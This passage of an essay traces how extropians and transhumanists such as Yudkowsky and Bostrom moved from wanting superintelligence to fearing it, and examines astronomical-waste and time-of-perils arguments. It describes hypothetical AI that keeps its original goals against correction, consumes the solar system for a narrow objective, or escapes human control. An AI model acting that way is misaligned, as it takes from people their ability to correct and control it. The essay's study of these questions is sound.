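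Fedorov would have said much the same of cryonics. Companies such as Alcor, which More later ran, preserve customers who sign a contract. When the *Ottawa Citizen* (1995) asked More about the environment, he said extropians needed to protect the Earth because they planned to live a long time and come back to it. He told the paper, "It's not our children and grandchildren Extropians are worried about. It's ourselves."

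A cryonics contract avoids the coercion that was a risk in Fedorov's common task, which gave neither the living nor the dead a way to opt out. Max More rejected compulsion even for the "good of the whole", and anyone could decline to be frozen. Timothy Leary had arranged to be frozen but cancelled shortly before he died in 1996, and chose cremation. More wrote about this in the last issue of *Extropy*, in an article titled "The Heat Death of Timothy Leary".

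The contract also leaves out everyone who cannot pay and everyone who died before the service existed. A customer may buy a place for a parent, as some Russian cryonicists have done, but the extropians' principles don't make this a duty. This difference from Fedorov still showed in 2025, when members of the extropians' list discussed him again. In *Nikolai Fedorov and technological resurrection*, BillK wondered whether evil people should be resurrected. Fedorov would have said yes, because children owe their lives to their parents whether or not the parents were good.

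## How did people who wanted superintelligence come to fear it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later helped to found AI safety, began among the extropians, campaigning for superintelligence, a mind far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. In *Sites*, a message to the extropians' mailing list, Yudkowsky (1996), then a teenager, announced the web essay "Staring into the Singularity". The essay was meant to convince readers that they could not comprehend such minds, and it offered them an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" About ten years later he was writing about AI as a threat to the whole world. He published throughout the intervening years, so the change is easy to follow.

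### From space colonies to Vinge

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) told the list that he had grown up with a copy of Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990) and had wanted to upload his mind, build his own planet and explore the galaxy without dying. The New Atlantis notes that Regis's book describes Alcor and the L5 Society and profiles Eric Drexler and Keith Henson. Ideas from the space and cryonics scene thus passed directly to a founder of AI safety, who recorded their influence ten years before he wrote his better-known recollections.

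One of those recollections, Yudkowsky's *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), names another influence. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, in which the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle replied to the Club of Rome, as O'Neill had. Yudkowsky took from it a picture of history in which engineers raise living standards and frightened people try to stop them. He also paraphrases Pournelle in calling the Earth "the cradle", a popular metaphor that More used too.

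Yudkowsky turned towards AI after reading a library copy of *True Names*, by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge had tried to extrapolate technological progress and found that he could not predict what would follow the creation of intelligences greater than our own. Yudkowsky remembered thinking that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

### Why a smarter mind seemed safe

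Yudkowsky expected an AI to improve itself very quickly once it could understand its own design. Max More was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would lead at once to something drastically superhuman. Yudkowsky (1998) answered him in *Singularity Analysis* with an argument about three quantities. Power is an AI's hardware, efficiency is how well its program uses that hardware, and intelligence is the result. A more intelligent AI can write itself a more efficient program, which makes it more intelligent again.

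How far the AI improves depends on the size of each gain in intelligence. In the simplest case, each gain is a fixed multiple of the one before. If the multiple is 0.5, the gains add up to twice the first one and the AI stalls. If it is 1 or more, the total never levels off. Yudkowsky admitted that humans all have roughly the same intelligence, which might indicate a barrier that would also stop AIs. But people do not redesign their own brains, so he thought their limits were poor evidence about a program that could redesign itself. He conceded several times that More might be right.

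He also believed that a superintelligence would be ethical, and he had an argument that building one was right in any case, which he reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). Either life has a meaning or it has none. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, so this possibility adds nothing to the expected value of any action and cannot affect which action is best. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning. They have argued for millennia about what it is, and a superintelligence could find out. If it then wiped out humanity, either that would be the right thing to do or nothing would be right or wrong, so nobody would have grounds to object.

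By September 1998, Yudkowsky had taken this reasoning to its conclusion. He was still sure that the "Powers", his name for superintelligences, would be ethical, but no longer sure that their ethics would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms. He wrote that his dedication would hardly change whether the chance of such outcomes was 0 or 90 per cent. He asked whether it was "so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater" and so gives meaning to all our dead ancestors.

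Fedorov, who wanted to bring the ancestors back to life, would have been appalled by this view. Tsiolkovsky might have agreed with it, and it is close to what Larry Page later told Musk. Nothing in the message points to a Russian source, and anyone who values intelligence above the beings who have it could reach the same view. Nearly three years before he published a plan to prevent AI from killing everyone, Yudkowsky had considered that it might, but he did not yet regard that outcome as a mistake.

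Eliezer Yudkowsky was first alarmed by nanotechnology. In about 1997 he was arguing with other technophiles who thought it would be easy to defend against molecular machines, some of whom proposed impregnable walls of diamond. He pointed out that diamond doesn't withstand a nuclear weapon and that attackers had held the advantage since 1945. By the end of the debate, he writes in *Raised in Technophilia*, he had noticed that all intelligent life from Earth was at risk. He decided to build AI before nanotechnology arrived, as he had already planned to do.

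*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) turned this into a programme. Yudkowsky wrote that someone would sooner or later create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that only a superintelligence could have a conscience. He opposed banning nanotechnology because he expected rogue states to develop it in secret and regulators to move on to AI. Suppressing technologies, he wrote, was "like trying to steer a car by shooting out the tires". He traced the movement's intellectual heritage to transhumanism and extropianism, and this hostility to controlling technology is part of that heritage.

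The case for racing to build superintelligence depends on the belief that it would be good. If it is as likely to kill everyone as a nanotechnological war is, building it first does not improve humanity's chances of survival.

### The premise that failed

By April 2001, when he revised the *Principles*, Yudkowsky had begun to qualify that belief. He recalled having been sure that a superintelligent mind would be "super-ethical", and now marked this "probably true". He marked it "unknown" whether such ethics would include kindness or love.

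Two months later, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, treated good behaviour as something engineers had to design. He argued that human selfishness came from evolution, so an AI need not have it. But an AI would not automatically share human judgement either. He discussed the example of an AI that has to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and turns the whole solar system into computing equipment, killing everyone. The AI would not need to hate people to do this, and it would have done what its makers asked. He also ruled out safeguards that relied on the AI being stupid or misinformed, since they would fail as it improved.

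Drexler and Ben Goertzel, who later became a leading modern cosmist, both praised the book-length paper. It still contained much of the old faith in superintelligence. Yudkowsky hoped that a perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. In his table of policies, he gave both regulation and relinquishment a minus sign.

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky dates the real break to some time after 2002, when he grasped the general idea of an optimisation process, meaning anything that steers the world towards some outcomes and away from others. Natural selection and chess programs both do this without thinking or caring about anything. Once he saw intelligence as a very powerful kind of steering, he had no reason to assume that more of it would change which outcomes a system steers towards.

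*The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* identifies what was wrong with Yudkowsky's earlier argument. He had imagined "should" as a force that would bind any mind that worked out what it ought to do, and then assumed that this was what people mean by "right". But a mind can know what people mean by "right" and have no wish to act on it. His reasoning about the possibility that life is meaningless didn't solve this problem, because he compared only a world where nothing matters with one where the superintelligence does what matters. He left out the world where human life matters and the superintelligence doesn't care.

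On his website, Yudkowsky explains why an AI that started with the wrong goals would be hard to correct. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill, because he does not want people to die. A mind that can edit its own goals will judge each change by the goals it already has, so it will tend to keep them. An AI that wanted only to solve the Riemann hypothesis would see a new concern for humanity as an obstacle to the proof.

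Yudkowsky never stopped believing that an AI could rapidly improve itself. He had once hoped this would quickly rescue people from war and death, but if the AI's goals might be wrong and would not correct themselves, people might get only one attempt to set them. Some philosophers still think that a sufficiently intelligent mind would recognise moral truths and be motivated by them. They may be right, but there is still reason for fear unless they can show that this is true of every such mind, including one trained to want something else.

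Yudkowsky's recollections may not be fully reliable. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* presents twelve of them as a study in irrational belief, so he had a reason to make his younger self look foolish. He also admits that people who were there have corrected his memory. But the dated texts support the main sequence of events. He was "still sure" in 1998 and thought the same claim "probably true" in 2001, and he now calls everything he wrote up to 2002 obsolete.

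### What Bostrom counted as a catastrophe

Nick Bostrom gave this fear its standard vocabulary. In "Existential Risks", which the World Transhumanist Association's journal published in 2002, he defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, quotes the same words from his paper of the following year on astronomical waste, the good lives lost when people delay or prevent the settlement of space. In the 2002 article he sorted the outcomes into four kinds:

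| Bostrom's name | What happens | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | A badly programmed superintelligence |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never become posthuman | A world government stops technological progress |
| Shriek | A narrow and undesirable form of posthumanity takes over | One uploaded mind seizes control |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what people value | Evolution favours minds without those values |

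Of Bostrom's categories of existential risk, only the bang can be described without mentioning posthumans. Ten billion people might live in peace on Earth until the oceans boil, but if they could have become posthuman and never did, Bostrom's definition would make this a crunch and put it in the same class as extinction. Max More had treated every limit on people as an obstacle to overcome, and Bostrom treated the permanent acceptance of such a limit as a catastrophe.

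Bostrom's definition of existential risk is also transhumanist in what it protects, which is intelligent life that originated on Earth. A machine that killed everyone and went on thinking would fit that description. Under a literal reading, the killing would be an existential catastrophe only if the machine's future were drastically worse than the one it replaced. Bostrom clearly considered such an outcome a disaster. He gave the example of a superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculator to solve a mathematical problem, and Yudkowsky had given a similar example the year before. But Bostrom's wording doesn't settle the question Yudkowsky asked in 1998, whether something greater could make up for the death of humanity.

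Other parts of the definition appeal to people with no interest in posthumans. A permanent world dictatorship, or a collapse from which civilisation never recovered, would also curtail humanity's potential, and many people would consider either almost as bad as extinction. The transhumanist part matters in practice mainly when someone proposes never to build superintelligence. By Bostrom's standard, a fifty-year pause would be harmless if it made superintelligence safer, but a permanent ban might itself be an existential catastrophe.

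### The institutions

Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association with the philosopher David Pearce in early 1998, for transhumanists of any political view. According to Bostrom, it had some 3,000 members in more than 100 countries by about 2005. The sociologist James Hughes became its secretary after a meeting in 2001 and organised its local groups. In 2005, Bostrom moved the study of existential risk into a university by founding the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Anders Sandberg, one of the regulars he remembered from the extropians' list, worked there with him. Oxford closed the institute in 2024.

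Yudkowsky's organisation was founded to build the superintelligence it later warned about. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) listed the technologies and resources needed to reach the Singularity and proposed an institution to do the work. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, followed in July 2000. A later paper, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues), gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from self-improving machines.

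From 2006 to 2012 the institute held yearly Singularity Summits, with support from the investor Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke at the 2010 summit. Legg had once worked for Goertzel's company Webmind, and he already took the danger from superintelligence seriously. Yudkowsky, who also feared superintelligence, introduced the two men to Thiel that year. Thiel's firm invested in DeepMind, which Hassabis and Legg were founding with Mustafa Suleyman and which was one of the first companies that set out to build superintelligence.

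### Strategy or change of mind?

Taillandier, in *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, describes how transhumanists' visions of the posthuman changed. Some promised revolution and others gradual improvement through the ethical use of technology, while a more conservative version seeks to reduce existential risk to preserve "intelligence and civilization in the long term". This fits Bostrom's definition of existential risk, since intelligence and civilisation could both outlast the human species. Taillandier's account describes the change more than it explains it. Transhumanists may have changed their story because they learned something or because the new story attracted more support.

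Mollie Gleiberman thinks transhumanists kept their goals of superintelligence, enhancement and space settlement but emphasized safety to make those goals more appealing. She calls this inoculation, which means admitting a project's flaws early to protect it from attack. The best evidence is a 2002 strategy text by Hughes, who urged transhumanists to abandon their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe and fairly shared. He argued that this would win them public support.

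The goal of building superintelligence survived. Bostrom said in 2015 that it would be "a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed". Nate Soares, who then headed Yudkowsky's institute, wrote in 2018 that never building such machines would be a tragedy comparable to being wiped out by them. Gleiberman's description of a Trojan horse seems to fit poorly, because both men said this in public.

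The dates also fit this explanation poorly. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* appeared the year before Hughes's text and rejected the government regulation that Hughes wanted transhumanists to embrace. In a 2002 appeal quoted by Gleiberman, the Singularity Institute asked donors, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" The institute was offering the Singularity as a remedy for cancer, AIDS and world hunger. If Yudkowsky, its founder, had adopted the danger as a selling point, it should have been prominent in the fundraising. He had instead worked it out in a long technical paper while the appeals still led with the benefits.

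Inoculation is also hard to test, because transhumanists who ignore the risks of AI can be called reckless optimists, and those who admit them can be accused of protecting the project. But a willingness to give up the technology should count against the theory, since people promoting a technology rarely ask governments to ban it. In 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* for governments to enforce an indefinite worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems. He had rejected such controls in 2001.

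In Yudkowsky's case, the participants' own explanation is the most convincing. He can name the premise he dropped, his dated writings show him losing confidence in it step by step, and his new conclusion meant giving up the project he had planned to spend his life on. Gleiberman's case is stronger for the wider movement. Hughes did recommend safety as a way to win support, and people who joined later may have found the language of risk respectable before they had examined the arguments. Gleiberman's account is not wholly independent of Taillandier's, since Taillandier commented on a draft.

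### The warnings that came before

People could worry about intelligent machines without wanting immortality or space colonies. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, gave two reasons why people might fail to control machines. The first, quoted in *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022), was a comparison with slavery. An owner wants a slave to be both clever and obedient, Wiener wrote, but a cleverer slave is more likely to insist "on his own way of doing things". Yudkowsky would have called this anthropomorphic, because a machine need not resent its orders. Wiener's second reason, in an article in *Science* the same year, doesn't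 depend on resentment. If people start a machine that they can't easily interrupt, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. The AI that uses up the solar system on a mathematical problem is an extreme case of a machine given the wrong purpose.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, described the intelligence explosion in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at everything would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and so on. He called the first such machine the last invention that humanity need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge (1993) includes this condition when quoting Good in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, but Bostrom leaves it out when he quotes the sentence in his history of transhumanism.

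Good both hoped for superintelligence and worried about it in 1965, though he belonged to no transhumanist movement. He opened his paper by saying that human survival depended on building a superintelligent machine early, much as Yudkowsky later thought that humanity could survive nanotechnology only with the help of AI.

Turing, Wiener and Good had therefore made most of the basic case, arguing that machines might escape human control, pursue a badly chosen purpose or improve themselves at a runaway pace. None of them founded an organisation to work on the problem, and hardly anyone else did for more than thirty years. Most AI researchers were struggling to write useful programs and had little reason to plan for superintelligence. Transhumanists had a reason because they expected it within their lifetimes and were counting on it. If they had not taken up the problem, other researchers would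 probably have returned to Wiener's question as AI improved, but they would have started later and without the institutes or the donors.

People who came to fear superintelligence might also have asked how the economy would shape it. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, observes that later writers followed Yudkowsky's 2001 paper in dividing superintelligences into friendly and hostile ones according to their programming. This division treats the danger as a technical problem and leaves out the economy that produces the machines. Pueyo imagines a world where engineers have solved the technical problem and governments leave everything else to the market. A firm grows by keeping the output left over after wages, payments to investors, taxes and wear on its equipment. Competition would favour the firms whose AI systems drove those payments down,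 until workers received only enough to survive, or nothing if machines could replace them. Owners would lose their income too, because firms that paid no dividends would outcompete firms that did.

Yudkowsky could reply that a machine that let people starve would be unfriendly by his definition, no matter who had chosen its goals. But in Pueyo's example, nobody chooses the goals; they emerge from competition, which is the "spontaneous order" of the Extropian Principles.

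## Why do arguments about AI risk count people who might live among the stars?

In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk partly by what humanity would lose if it never fulfilled its potential. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that potential by counting the people who could live around other stars. He concluded that utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total well-being in them, should make reducing existential risk their priority "number one, two, three and four". Writers on AI have since used the argument to explain why extinction would be so much worse than any other disaster.

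Bostrom began by describing suns "illuminating and heating empty rooms". Their energy could support happy people but currently supports nobody, so he saw a loss in every year that passes before humanity uses it.

### Counting the missing people

Bostrom confined his estimate to the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and took it to contain about ten trillion (10¹³) stars. He assumed that an average star could support ten billion biological humans. To estimate how many minds running on computers a star could support, he divided the computing power it might supply, 10⁴² operations a second, by the 10¹⁷ operations a second that a human brain might need.

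| | Biological humans | Minds on computers |
|---|---|---|
| People per star at any time | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁵ |
| People in the supercluster at any time | 10²³ | 10³⁸ |
| Potential lives lost per second of delay | Over 10¹³ | About 10²⁹ |

The last row follows, with some rounding, if each life lasts a century, or about three billion seconds. Bostrom set aside a larger estimate by Ćirković because it assumed that people could use all the available energy, which no known technology comes close to doing.

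Computer minds make the second column much larger than the first, but they belong in the count only if they have experiences. Functionalists would expect them to. Someone who disagrees can use the first column, which still gives a loss of ten trillion potential lives for each second of delay. Bostrom thought the exact numbers didn't matter, only that they were huge. Both columns assume that humanity can reach other galaxies and will find them empty. Bostrom chose one supercluster partly because in a larger region another civilization might arrive first.

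### Why delay turned out to be cheap

Bostrom considered whether these figures call for haste and concluded that avoiding extinction matters more. Settling the supercluster one second earlier would add more lives than all charities have ever helped, but a delay removes only the first few years of a very long future, while extinction removes all of it.

Suppose the usable future lasts a billion years and every year in it is equally good. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point then adds ten million years to what humanity can expect, while a delay of ten million years takes away at most that much. If survival is uncertain, the delay takes away less, because a civilisation that dies out anyway loses nothing by it. Raising the chance of survival from 50 to 51 per cent would therefore make up for a delay of almost twenty million years.

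A fifty-year pause in AI development would lose fifty of the billion years. By this calculation, the pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by one chance in twenty million. Someone who longs for superintelligence can therefore consistently want to postpone it. The same calculation gives almost no weight to people who would die during the pause but might have been cured by an earlier AI.

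Bostrom argued that the conclusion does not require utilitarianism. A person could value friendship, character or beauty as well as happiness and still reach it, as long as they think more of these things is better and that it matters little when they exist. He allowed for some discounting of the future, but a constant yearly rate changes the result. At 1 per cent a year, an endless future is worth only as much as a hundred undiscounted years, and a one-percentage-point reduction in risk would justify a delay of about one year.

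### The cosmic endowment

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called these resources humanity's "cosmic endowment" and made a larger estimate. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary, the endowment could power at least 10⁸⁵ computer operations, enough for 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives. This figure is a total for the whole future and covers far more stars than the 2003 figures, which were rates. Pablo (2022) reports on the Effective Altruism Forum that Bostrom and two co-authors later estimated that humanity could reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars, enough for about 10³⁵ biological humans.

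To make the number vivid, Bostrom represents all the happiness in one life as a teardrop of joy, in a passage quoted on the page *cosmic endowment*. The drops would fill the Earth's oceans every second for "a hundred billion billion millennia", and he says it is important to make sure that they "truly are tears of joy". In a book about superintelligence this is a warning, because a machine with the wrong goals could also settle the stars and fill them with something worthless or miserable. Yet most of the 10⁵⁸ lives belong to computer minds, so we cannot tell from the total alone whether people or their replacements are living them.

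Bostrom coined the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from delaying space settlement. According to the forum's entry on *astronomical waste*, longtermists today typically use it to mean the loss from never settling space, or from settling it badly.

The philosopher William MacAskill made this case to a wider public in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In passages quoted by The Latecomer, he writes that a civilisation "twice as long or twice as large is twice as good" and calls this a moral case for settling space. He also wants humanity to spend many centuries working out its values before it spreads. The two positions are compatible under Bostrom's arithmetic, since a thousand years of reflection would take only a millionth of a billion-year future.

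The estimates also appear in AI safety reference material. *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment, estimates 10⁵⁴ years of good-quality life by what it calls "extreme handwaving". In March 2026 a user of the forum LessWrong reposted Bostrom's passage as *How big is the cosmic endowment*. The user recalled that reading it in 2019 had shown them that the long-term future was "astronomically more important than whatever happens on Earth this millennium".

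### Tsiolkovsky's sum and Bostrom's

Tsiolkovsky's figure of two billion times the Earth's energy comes from a 1929 essay on the aims of space travel. It is the Sun's total output divided by the share that reaches the Earth. In "The Plant of the Future", from the same year, he estimated how many people sunlight could feed. He calculated that with perfect crops, an average square metre of the Earth's surface could yield 625 kilograms of flour a year, about twice what one person eats. Even crops that used a fifth of the sunlight could feed 100,000 times the two billion people then alive, though he admitted that so many people would be "unacceptably cramped".

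Multiplying these two results, which Tsiolkovsky did not do, gives room for about 4 × 10²³ people around the Sun alone. That is more than Bostrom's cautious estimate for the entire supercluster. Both men divided the energy of the stars by the energy one person needs.

Bostrom could have read the 1929 essay in English. A Moscow publisher included it in *The Call of the Cosmos* in the early 1960s, and a translation for the US Air Force followed in 1966. But he does not cite it. According to his footnotes, he took his figures for the computing power of a star from Drexler's work on nanotechnology and a manuscript by Robert Bradbury on "Matrioshka brains", giant computers built in shells around a star. His estimates for the brain came from Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Robin Hanson commented on a draft. Much of this came directly from the extropians' circle. Bradbury's shells develop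 the idea that Dyson took from Stapledon. The resemblance to Tsiolkovsky therefore arose independently.

Tsiolkovsky also had a different reason from Bostrom's for wanting more people. He expected a larger population to have a better social order and more geniuses to lead it, whereas Bostrom counted each good life as valuable in itself. In *The Cosmic Philosophy*, Tsiolkovsky reasons that at least a million billion planets already have life and intelligence no less perfect than ours, in which case humanity's extinction would waste very little.

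Fedorov is closer to Bostrom here. The Latecomer explains that he believed the universe was empty of life and that humanity had a mission to fill it with consciousness. But he wanted to fill it with people who had already lived, and he wanted births to stop. Bostrom's potential people have no parents yet, and nobody owes them a debt for the gift of life.

### Sidgwick, Parfit and Sagan

The idea that it is a loss when possible people are never born comes from utilitarian philosophy. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that when a person lives does not affect the value of their happiness. He also held that a larger population is better if it has more total happiness, even when the average person is less happy. Bostrom's conclusion follows from these two claims if enough people could live among the stars.

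Derek Parfit applied this idea to extinction in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild and the Earth would stay habitable for at least another billion years. He thought most people would say the opposite. He named Sidgwick in the same passage, so the link between the two philosophers is direct.

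Carl Sagan had estimated the loss a year earlier, in an article about nuclear war. He assumed that the population would stay constant, people would live for about a century and humanity would last ten million years, as a successful species might. On those assumptions, 500 trillion people were still to come, and extinction would be about a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions. Fear of nuclear war is enough to explain both his argument and Parfit's.

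Bostrom's 2003 paper doesn't cite Sidgwick, Parfit or Sagan. It does say that utilitarians usually don't discount later lives, and it thanks the moral philosophers John Broome and Roger Crisp for their comments. Bostrom therefore shared Sidgwick's premises through contemporary utilitarian philosophy, whether or not he took them from Sidgwick's book. By 2013 he was citing Parfit directly, for the point that Earth could remain habitable for a billion years. Sagan's influence is easiest to document in the work of the philosopher Toby Ord, who quotes him on the danger of growing powerful without growing wise.

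Sagan's and Parfit's arguments about extinction did not depend on space travel. By Sagan's count, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth five trillion lives, even if nobody ever left the Earth. Settling the stars makes the total much larger, but it was not what first led philosophers to treat extinction as uniquely bad.

### Can anyone lose a life they never had?

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. People who are never born do not suffer from missing the future, so the 10²⁹ potential lives that Bostrom counted as lost each second are no loss to anyone. Extinction would still kill everyone alive, and Bostrom put the harm of six billion people losing an average of forty years each "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. He added that some living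 people might survive to enjoy a settled universe, which would give them a reason to want technology sooner.

On this view, reducing the risk by one percentage point would still be worth as much as saving 60 million people, but it would have to compete with other good causes.

Defenders of future people reply that the strict person-affecting view has an unacceptable consequence. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations the people alive are different from those who would otherwise have existed. Bostrom accepts in a footnote that future people then give a person-affecting utilitarian no general reason to act. Parfit had used the same fact against such views. If a country uses up its resources and leaves people in the twenty-third century poor, those people cannot complain that they are worse off, because under a more careful policy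 they would never have been born. Most of us think the country has still done something wrong.

This is a good objection to the strict view, but it does not show that Bostrom's view is right. Someone can believe that we should not leave future people in misery without believing that we should create as many happy people as possible. The astronomical waste argument depends on the second belief, which the example of the poor descendants does not support.

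### Tiny chances of vast stakes

Bostrom wrote that if our actions have "even the slightest effect" on whether humanity settles space, that effect matters more than their effect on when it does so. With 10⁵⁸ lives at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by one chance in 10⁴⁸ would be worth ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. But nobody could know whether a given donation or law lowered the risk by that amount or raised it.

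In 2007 Yudkowsky named a version of this problem "Pascal's mugging". A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to kill an unimaginable number of people in another universe. The threat is almost certainly false, but the stranger can always name a number big enough to offset its low probability. Anyone who strictly maximises expected value seems obliged to pay.

People who work on AI risk usually answer that their probabilities are not tiny. Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, with AI contributing a major part of the risk. An international effort that reduced this chance by a percentage point would be more like a vaccination programme than Pascal's mugging. One donor's contribution would reduce the risk far less, but one vote also has a very small effect on a national election.

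I think this answer succeeds, though it also makes the largest figures less important. With eight billion people alive, one percentage point is already worth 80 million lives. The 10⁵⁸ is decisive mainly when the chance of success is minute, which is when people have the least reason to trust their estimate of that chance. After reading the comments on the 2026 LessWrong post, its author added that how much to care about space "isn't super related to the figure". The author gave a different reason, drawn from theories about how to take account of agents in parts of the universe that nobody here can ever contact.

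### What if the danger never ends?

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count fully and that we should maximise expected value. He objects to the assumption that humanity will last a billion years. Avoiding extinction this century secures those years only if humanity also survives every later century, so writers who think the risk is high now have to explain why it would fall.

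Suppose that the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding these chances gives the number of further centuries that humanity can expect to complete:

(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*)/*r*

When *r* is small, this is about 1/*r*. A risk of 0.1 per cent gives 999 centuries, 1 per cent gives 99, and 20 per cent gives four. To expect to last a billion years, humanity would need a risk of about one in ten million per century.

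A risk of 20 per cent per century also reduces the value of safety. Surviving the present century is then worth five centuries, the present one and the four expected after it. One percentage point of extra safety is therefore worth 1 per cent of five centuries, or five years, compared with ten million years under Bostrom's assumptions.

Thorstad also considers futures in which later centuries are worth more than ours. If people spread in every direction at a constant speed, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and the value of a century might grow with it. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent, would then be worth about sixty centuries like the present one, compared with a tenth of a century if value did not grow. Expansion into space therefore makes a large difference, but most of its value lies in a distant future that humanity would probably not reach at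 that level of risk.

Bostrom's figures suggest a reply to Thorstad, whose models cover only steady expansion. If computers around the Sun could support 10²⁵ minds, the population might become a million billion times larger without anyone travelling to another star. Even if it stayed that large for only a few centuries, it would include an astronomical number of lives. This reply works only if the minds are conscious and humanity builds the computers soon. Anyone who makes it also gives up the cautious estimate, which did not rely on computer-based minds.

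The more common reply is that the danger is temporary. Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has acquired the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to limit that power. Thorstad calculates how much reducing risk would be worth if the danger were temporary. The next table shows the value of cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent, measured in multiples of the present century's value, if the risk otherwise stays at 20 per cent until the perils end and then falls.

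| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

If the perils last two centuries and the later risk is one in ten million, the same formula gives about 160,000 centuries, or 16 million years, which is close to Bostrom's result. The two men agree on the arithmetic but differ over how soon and how completely the danger will pass.

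Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the danger to pass. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser and more united. But several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so Thorstad estimates that uniting humanity would make safety at most twenty times more important to whoever governs. In a model by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies spend more on safety because further consumption matters less to them. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the risks that worry pessimists most come from technology. Settling other planets would help mainly against natural disasters, which Ord thinks have only a one in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity's future this century.

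These doubts do not show that the risk will stay high. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that Thorstad's result requires near certainty that humanity will never reduce the risk to almost nothing. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the risk falls to one in ten million after two centuries, cutting today's risk by a tenth is worth 1,600 centuries in expectation. To bring that value below one century, a sceptic would have to put the chance of lasting safety below one in 160,000, and it is hard to see what could justify such confidence. The stakes may therefore still be enormous, but anyone who cites the size of the cosmic endowment should multiply it by the chance that humanity ever becomes that safe.

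Reducing one danger would not achieve this. *Space settlement and the time of perils* (Rendall, 2024) points out that humanity would have to reduce all of them. Preventing an AI disaster adds little to the expected future if engineered diseases remain as dangerous as before.

Many people who worry about AI have an answer to this, which Thorstad mentions only in a footnote and defers discussing. Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence might place civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. It would have to prevent wars, plagues and rival AIs for millions of years without losing its purpose or becoming a tyrant. If people could build such a system, making the first superintelligence safe would avert one disaster and also protect everyone who came later. If they could not, a dangerous AI would still threaten eight billion people, but the argument from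 10⁵⁸ lives would depend on the time of perils ending some other way.

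## Does the wish to end death argue for building AI faster?

The eight billion people alive today could also gain from superintelligence, because it might stop them from growing old and dying. People who hope for this see ageing as a technical problem. Bodies wear out as damage builds up in cells and tissues, and medicine might one day slow or repair it. A superintelligence could do the research much faster than people can. Anyone who accepts this has reason to hurry, because people are dying in the meantime, but also to be careful, because a badly designed superintelligence might kill everyone.

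### The dragon

The best-known statement of the premise is Bostrom's (2002) story *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant*, which the *Journal of Medical Ethics* republished in 2005. In it, a dragon eats 10,000 people a day, and later 100,000, all of them old. The king builds a railway to deliver the victims, and learned men explain that the dragon has its place in the natural order. Engineers eventually find a material that can pierce its scales, but they struggle to get the king's attention and then need twelve years to build a missile. After the missile kills the dragon, the king asks why they started so late.

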